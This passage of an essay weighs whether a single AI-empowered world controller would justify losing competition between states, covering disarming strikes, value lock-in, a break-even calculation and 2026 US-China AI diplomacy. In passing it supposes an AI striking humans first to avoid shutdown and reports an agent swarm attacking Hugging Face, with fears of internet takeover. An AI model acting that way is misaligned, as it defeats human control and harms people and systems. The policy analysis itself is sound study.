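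Fearon, whose account of bargaining explains this kind of war, doubts that anyone could gain an unbeatable lead over a nuclear power. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a disarming attack would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and that the attacker couldn't test it realistically beforehand. If an attacker has to destroy 200 launchers and has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance that at least one survives is 87 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent for each launcher, it is 18 per cent. The defender can also add decoys, hide more weapons or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country by truck, which even a perfect missile defence wouldn't stop.

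This is a powerful objection to the idea that one country could use AI to conquer the world. If Fearon is right, nobody could force a nuclear state to accept a controller. Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and that guessing what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal may be like gorillas guessing how humans would defeat them. Fearon answers that if people may imagine AI having any power at all, they can't usefully discuss policy. He adds that nobody could then trust even their own government with it, which is a fair warning to people who assume the controller would be on their side.

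Leaders who don't believe Fearon's argument could still go to war. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AI to do, regardless of what it can do. A government could therefore start a war to stop an AI controller that would never have existed.

Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a state will soon start a war to stop a rival from building superintelligence. Many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it's hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear rival over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it. Humans and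 an AI might also have reason to strike each other first, if the humans feared losing control and the AI could predict that they would try to shut it down.

The best way to avoid such wars may be to give up trying to dominate. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race. Patell and Guest look for ways the country could prove that it wouldn't threaten other countries' survival. They find this difficult because a penalty that seems large today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer, and because leaders change, or may become more aggressive once they can get what they want. Some measures that make domination physically hard might work. But a country that couldn't threaten its rivals' survival would have to leave them independent and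 armed, so it wouldn't be a singleton.

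## Would ending war be worth the lost competition?

Even if a single AI controller, or singleton, could be created without a war and then kept the peace, people would lose something, because independent states correct one another's mistakes. Bostrom lists five ways outsiders limit the damage when a state goes wrong, none of which would work against a bad singleton. Rivals can overtake the state, foreign governments can invade or intervene, its people can emigrate, knowledge from abroad can filter in, and better-run countries can give its people a model for reform.

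### What outsiders do for a failing state

Knowledge from abroad can repair a government's mistake, as it did in Soviet biology. In 1948 Stalin backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and the government stopped teaching and research in the subject. Biologists in Britain and the United States carried on, and in 1953 they worked out the structure of DNA. When Lysenko fell from favour in the mid-1960s, Soviet universities could bring genetics back from abroad. If Stalin had ruled the whole world, they would have had to rebuild the subject from what their dismissed geneticists remembered.

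The success of rival states contributed to China's market reforms. In the autumn of 1978, Deng Xiaoping toured a car factory in Japan and visited Singapore. Both countries had grown much richer than China. He began the reforms that December.

Only one of Bostrom's five corrections, foreign intervention, requires an army. Vietnam needed one to stop the Khmer Rouge, but Deng could see a Japanese factory without a war. This supports the reading that war is a by-product of competition, since independent states could keep most of these corrections while at peace.

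The corrections often fail, though. North Koreans have lived next to a richer South for about fifty years. Their government punishes people who try to leave or who watch South Korean television, and its nuclear weapons deter an invasion. Having many states has done little for North Koreans, but it has confined the failure to about 26 million people out of eight billion. Bostrom writes that under a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket," so a similar failure could affect everyone.

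A good controller might deliberately keep a variety of societies within its domain, as Bostrom suggests, but they would survive only as long as it allowed them to.

### Lock-in

A bad controller would do more harm the longer it lasted. Lock-in means that nobody can change certain values or institutions for a very long time. *What is lock-in* reports the physicist Jess Riedel's definition, under which an AI singleton's values are locked in if they don't change.

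In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI could make an institution last for millions of years or more. Institutions drift today partly because the people who run them die and their successors interpret the rules differently. An AI system could store an exact record of its founders' aims and check each new version of itself against it. If it kept three copies, each with an independent 1 per cent chance per year of an error in a given line, a majority vote on that line could fail only if at least two copies had errors there, which has a chance of about 0.03 per cent per year. More copies would reduce this risk further, and keeping them far apart would protect against local disasters.

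An exact record doesn't settle what the founders would have wanted in a situation they never imagined. The AI would also have to preserve their judgment, which is much harder than preserving a text. Holden Karnofsky used lock-in to argue that this could be the most important century in history, but later called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in “most important century”*. He had been discussing societies that stay stable for billions of years. A tyranny that lasted a thousand years would still be terrible, and the system maintaining it could be much less reliable.

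Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think lock-in could happen without a conqueror if the world's main powers agreed to set up an institution that caused it, perhaps with good intentions. But well-meaning people can be badly wrong. If the governments of 1700 had fixed their laws for ever, slavery would still be legal in much of the world.

### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation can show how much these losses would have to matter. It compares a world of independent powers with a world under a single controller by the expected value of each one's future after 100 years. It assigns a value of 1 to a plural world that survives the century and 0 to a permanently ruined one.

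Let h be the chance in any year that war permanently ruins civilisation. The plural world survives with probability (1 − h)^100, and this is also its expected value. The controller prevents such wars, but it has a probability q of being disastrous, which also counts as 0. If it turns out well, its future is worth d. The controller is therefore the better choice if

(1 − q)d > (1 − h)^100.

If q is 5 per cent and h is 0.1 per cent, the plural world has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and the controller is worth having only if d exceeds about 0.95. Anyone who thinks ending competition would reduce the future's value by more than a twentieth should then reject the controller. If h is 0.5 per cent, the plural world's chance of survival falls to 61 per cent and d need only exceed about 0.64, so the controller would be worth having even if ending competition reduced the future's value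 by a third.

| Yearly chance of ruin (h) | d must exceed, if q is 5% | if q is 20% | if q is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.90 |
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 1.13 | 1.81 |
| 0.5% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 1.21 |
| 1% | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.73 |

For d to be above 1, a good controller would have to produce a better future than independent powers would if they survived. Bostrom gives some reasons to think it could. For example, a singleton could prevent a wasteful race to colonise space, or stop one group from using a technological lead to seize most of the world's resources.

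Someone who expects a controller to slow invention may still put d close to 1, because a civilisation that lasts a million years loses little if some discoveries arrive a century late. But if the controller locked in a serious moral mistake, the loss would last as long as the controller did. So lock-in probably affects d more than slower invention does.

Nobody knows h or q. The philosopher Toby Ord guessed in *The Precipice* (2020) that nuclear war has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century. That is an h of roughly 0.001 per cent, a hundredth of the 0.1 per cent in the example. With a q of 5 per cent, d would have to exceed 1.05. Ord also thinks that war between great powers would make other dangers worse, but even if war in all its forms had a 3 per cent chance of ruining civilisation this century, d would still have to exceed 1.02.

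On these figures, the controller is not worth having unless it is better than peaceful competition in other ways. Someone who expects one of Bostrom's black-ball inventions will put h much higher than Ord's figure. Bostrom says his argument for global governance is about as strong as the probability that such an invention is coming. He lists several points against world government and does not judge whether it would be good overall.

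### What the calculation leaves out

The formula omits several things that could change the answer. Each row below makes one change to the example where q is 5 per cent.

| Change to the example | d must exceed, if h is 0.1% | if h is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Recoverable wars cost the plural world 5% of its value | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| The controller has its own 0.1% yearly risk of ruin | 1.05 | 0.70 |
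| h halves every 25 years | 1.02 | 0.89 |
| Creating the controller has a 10% chance of causing a ruinous war | 1.06 | 0.71 |
| A disastrous controller counts as −1 instead of 0 | 1.01 | 0.69 |
| The horizon is 20 years | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| The horizon is 500 years | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The formula leaves out recoverable wars, which include almost every war in history. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would count as no loss if civilisation eventually recovered. The 5 per cent in the table could stand for an even chance of a war that destroys a tenth of the future's value. Someone who cares mainly about people alive in this century would give recoverable wars far more weight than the formula does.

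The controller's own risk matters because q covers only the chance that it is bad from the start. A good controller might later fall to a coup, or a faulty upgrade might change its goals. If this risk is as large as h, the two cancel out, and d alone has to make up for q.

Treaties and better defences could lower h over time, but new weapons could raise it, in which case the table is too favourable to the plural world.

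The time horizon makes the biggest difference. If h stays constant, a plural world almost certainly destroys itself eventually, so even a poor controller looks attractive over a long enough horizon. But nobody has good reason to think that h will stay constant for 500 years, or that a controller would create no risks of its own in that time, so it would be a mistake to choose a world government because of that row.

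The formula also assumes that people must decide now. Suppose ten years of research could reduce q from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, and d is 1. Creating a controller today has an expected value of 0.95. Waiting has an expected value of 0.97 if h is 0.1 per cent, but only 0.93 if h is 0.5 per cent. People who wait can still change their minds, which they may never be able to do after creating a controller.

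Bostrom replies that governments would need years to build worldwide surveillance and enforcement, but might have only days to respond to a black ball. This is a good reason to prepare some emergency powers in advance, but a weaker reason to create a permanent ruler. Bostrom admits that even a system on standby could make oppression more likely.

### Can later prosperity justify earlier deaths?

The calculation adds together the lives of people in different generations. This means weighing the death of a German peasant from plague in 1635 against the benefits of the steam engine, though the peasant got none of them. In his 1784 essay, Kant found it strange that earlier generations should labour on a building that only later ones would have the luck to live in. John Rawls made a more general objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that one person may sensibly accept pain now for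 a benefit later, but if one person suffers and another benefits, the one who suffers is not compensated.

Someone who defends accepting war for the sake of competition might ask what people would choose if they didn't know which generation they would be born into. A newborn in preindustrial Europe could expect to live about 35 years, and one born there today can expect about 80. Many people would accept some risk of dying in a war to live in a history that led to longer lives, but only if the war was necessary for that result. Most of the gains from competition seem to have come from copying, trade and freedom to leave, so a sensible person would choose those without the plague and the armies.

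Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) points out that large events change who meets whom and therefore who is born. Without the Thirty Years' War, almost no one alive today would have existed. So we can't say that the war made us better off than we would otherwise have been, only that the world now contains better lives than it might have. Philosophers disagree about how much weight that deserves against the deaths of actual people.

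These objections also apply to a controller. Its supporters would ask people alive today to give up their independence, and perhaps much more, for the safety of people not yet born. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb, and he expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If it's wrong to sacrifice soldiers for future prosperity, then locking up innocent people for future peace may be wrong too.

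Choosing a policy today differs from judging the past, because nobody can now save the peasant of 1635. When a government keeps its independence, the citizens who face some risk of war also benefit from being able to leave for other states, copy what those states do and criticise their own government. This is easier to defend than one generation suffering while another benefits, provided the risk is small and the citizens have some say in it.

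### Would AI research replace rivalry?

If AI systems could make most discoveries, a controller might not need rival states. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI now regularly makes impressive breakthroughs in mathematics. A controller could put millions of AI researchers to work on different approaches to the same problem. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton might even use evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants and keep the most successful, to increase diversity within its domain.

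This is plausible for problems whose answers a computer can check. A mathematical proof is valid or invalid no matter who wrote it. Laws and ways of life are harder to test because their success depends on what people want. The people who live under a law can say whether it works, but their government may not want to listen. If they move to another country, that is fairly reliable evidence that the law wasn't working for them.

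A large number of researchers also won't help if they all make the same mistakes. If five independent groups each have a 20 per cent chance of noticing a flaw in an important theory, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 67 per cent. A thousand copies of one AI system that share its blind spots may still have only a 20 per cent chance between them. A careful controller could train different systems to reduce this problem, but it might not know how they needed to differ.

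The Soviet Union had excellent geneticists in 1948, but the government wouldn't let them work. More geneticists, or faster ones, would not have changed that.

Companies already provide much of the rivalry in AI research. The blogger Alberto Romero notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress at the frontier. Their rivalry doesn't depend on separate states, so it might continue under a world government. But a controller whose power rested on AI would have a strong reason to stop anyone else from building better AI. It could more safely allow competition in medicine or shoes.

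### A history that somebody survived to write

Europe's experience could make rivalry look safer than it is, because only societies that survive can study their past. If rival states on 100 planets developed nuclear weapons and destroyed civilization on 40 of them, scholars on the other 60 would all find that rivalry had led to progress without ruin. Bostrom says that humanity has avoided a "black ball," a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, because "we have just been lucky," not because of care or wisdom.

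This problem matters less for European history before 1945, because no weapon then could have wiped out humanity and people would have been around to study Europe however its wars had ended. The bigger problem for that period is that scholars chose to study Europe because it grew rich. India in the eighteenth century was also divided and at war, but nobody would pick it to show that rivalry leads to an industrial revolution.

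Philosophers disagree about whether our survival in the nuclear age is evidence of safety. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2010 that observers tend to underestimate dangers that would have prevented them from existing, an effect they called an "anthropic shadow". Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), doubts that the effect gives us any reason to correct our estimates.

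Whether survival counts as evidence about the risk of ruin makes less difference than one might expect. Suppose the yearly risk is either 0.1 per cent or 1 per cent, and both seem equally likely at first. A world would have a 92 per cent chance of surviving eighty years at the lower risk and a 45 per cent chance at the higher one. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, the lower risk becomes 67 per cent likely; if it is no evidence at all, the probability stays at 50 per cent. Either way, the chance that the risk is high is at least about one in three.

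Near misses are useful evidence because people survived to report them. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An incident like this suggests that the peace depended partly on luck, but it doesn't give us a value for h, since other officers might also have stopped a launch.

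### One power or many?

People who favour central control often start from nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled the world's uranium and its dangerous nuclear plants. The United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm first, and the plan failed. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a similar arrangement for AI, in which only a Multinational AGI Consortium could build the most advanced AI and its member governments would stop everyone else from doing so.

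A body of this kind would end racing and could spend more time on safety. It would also hold the most powerful technology in the world with no competitor to expose its mistakes. If it became able to overrule its members, it would be a singleton, whatever its formal status under its charter.

Those who prefer many powers worry most that such a body will fall into the wrong hands. Forethought, a research group in Oxford that studies the effects of advanced AI, has published much of the recent work on concentrated power. In 2024 some of its researchers, including Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, asked whether Western countries should merge their AI projects. They thought a merger would reduce racing within the West but could make China race harder, and that its effect on security was unclear. They tentatively concluded that it would be a mistake, mainly because it would put so much power in one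 place. In later work on AI-assisted coups, Forethought recommends that several institutions share access to the strongest systems and that outsiders check these systems for hidden loyalties.

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", short for defensive or decentralised acceleration. It would speed up inventions that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software. If defence becomes easier than attack, small groups can stay independent without threatening anyone. Buterin points to Switzerland, whose mountains helped it keep its freedom. His proposal extends Jervis's point about fortifications, and in the calculation it would lower h without a controller.

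Its weakness is that nobody can choose which inventions are possible. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home, a filter or a software update would not protect a city. Adding powers could also strengthen the case for a controller. Suppose each power has an independent 0.05 per cent chance a year of causing permanent ruin. Then h is about 0.1 per cent with two powers and about 0.5 per cent with ten, and the value that d must exceed drops from 0.95 to 0.64.

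Buterin seems to accept that defence may not be enough. In 2025 he also discussed an emergency brake for AI. The most powerful chips would stop working unless several international bodies signed a new permission every week, which would cover all of the chips or none. No government could stop only its rivals' chips, which makes the idea fairer than most.

Calling AI "plural" understates how concentrated it already is. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts America's share of global AI computing capacity at roughly 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the European Union's at about 5 per cent. Squaring these shares and adding them, as Cederman and colleagues did for territory, gives a concentration score of about 0.59, compared with 0.23 for Europe's territory in 1790. A treaty between two governments could therefore cover most of the world's AI, but smaller countries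 would have little influence over the result.

### Rivals under common limits

Some people want to keep several powers but bind them with common rules. If a treaty cut h from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent, a controller would be worth having only if d exceeded 0.95, rather than 0.64, and the outside corrections would survive. Bostrom's own argument requires less than a full world government. He says global institutions would have to prevent great-power wars and control the most dangerous technologies, but needn't make states cooperate on much else.

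In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that July. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm might take over much of the internet. He thought that even one or two extra years before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

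His plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This doesn't make Amodei wrong about the risk, but it's a good reason for someone else to write the rules.

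Under the plan, China would also have to accept a weaker position. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips. Romero reports that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. On Fearon's account of bargaining, China would accept a limit only if it gained by doing so, and it would gain little by promising to stay behind. Fist and colleagues would answer that a larger American lead gives the United States more leverage in negotiations and more time to manage the risks, but that lead might also convince China that it has to hurry.

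In late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets their statements side by side. They are almost identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

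Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported a broader statement by Xi that AI should stay under human control. The promise builds on the two countries' November 2024 agreement not to leave decisions about nuclear weapons to AI.

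These steps are useful, but they are far from binding limits on how fast anyone develops AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global AI rules at the same summit. Three days before the summit, the United States restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) describes China's objections. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* finds no major breakthrough in the talks.

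In a second essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for laws that would include speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's safety standards remain far too low and that by racing it encourages others to race. Amodei concedes part of this when he writes that being ahead also accelerates the field.

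The Korea Times article goes further than Amodei and proposes that voluntary promises lead to binding rules enforced by an international body. Such a body would need a way to detect violations. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let inspectors into each other's bases. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of breaking it. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme after signing it.

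AI is harder to inspect than missiles, because a program can be copied in secret and the same chips can serve a hospital or an army. But training the largest models takes huge data centres, which use so much electricity that a government would struggle to hide them. Fist and colleagues want governments to speed up work on tools for checking agreements between parties that don't trust each other. If developers learn to train dangerous systems on much less hardware, counting data centres will no longer be enough to check that an agreement is being kept.
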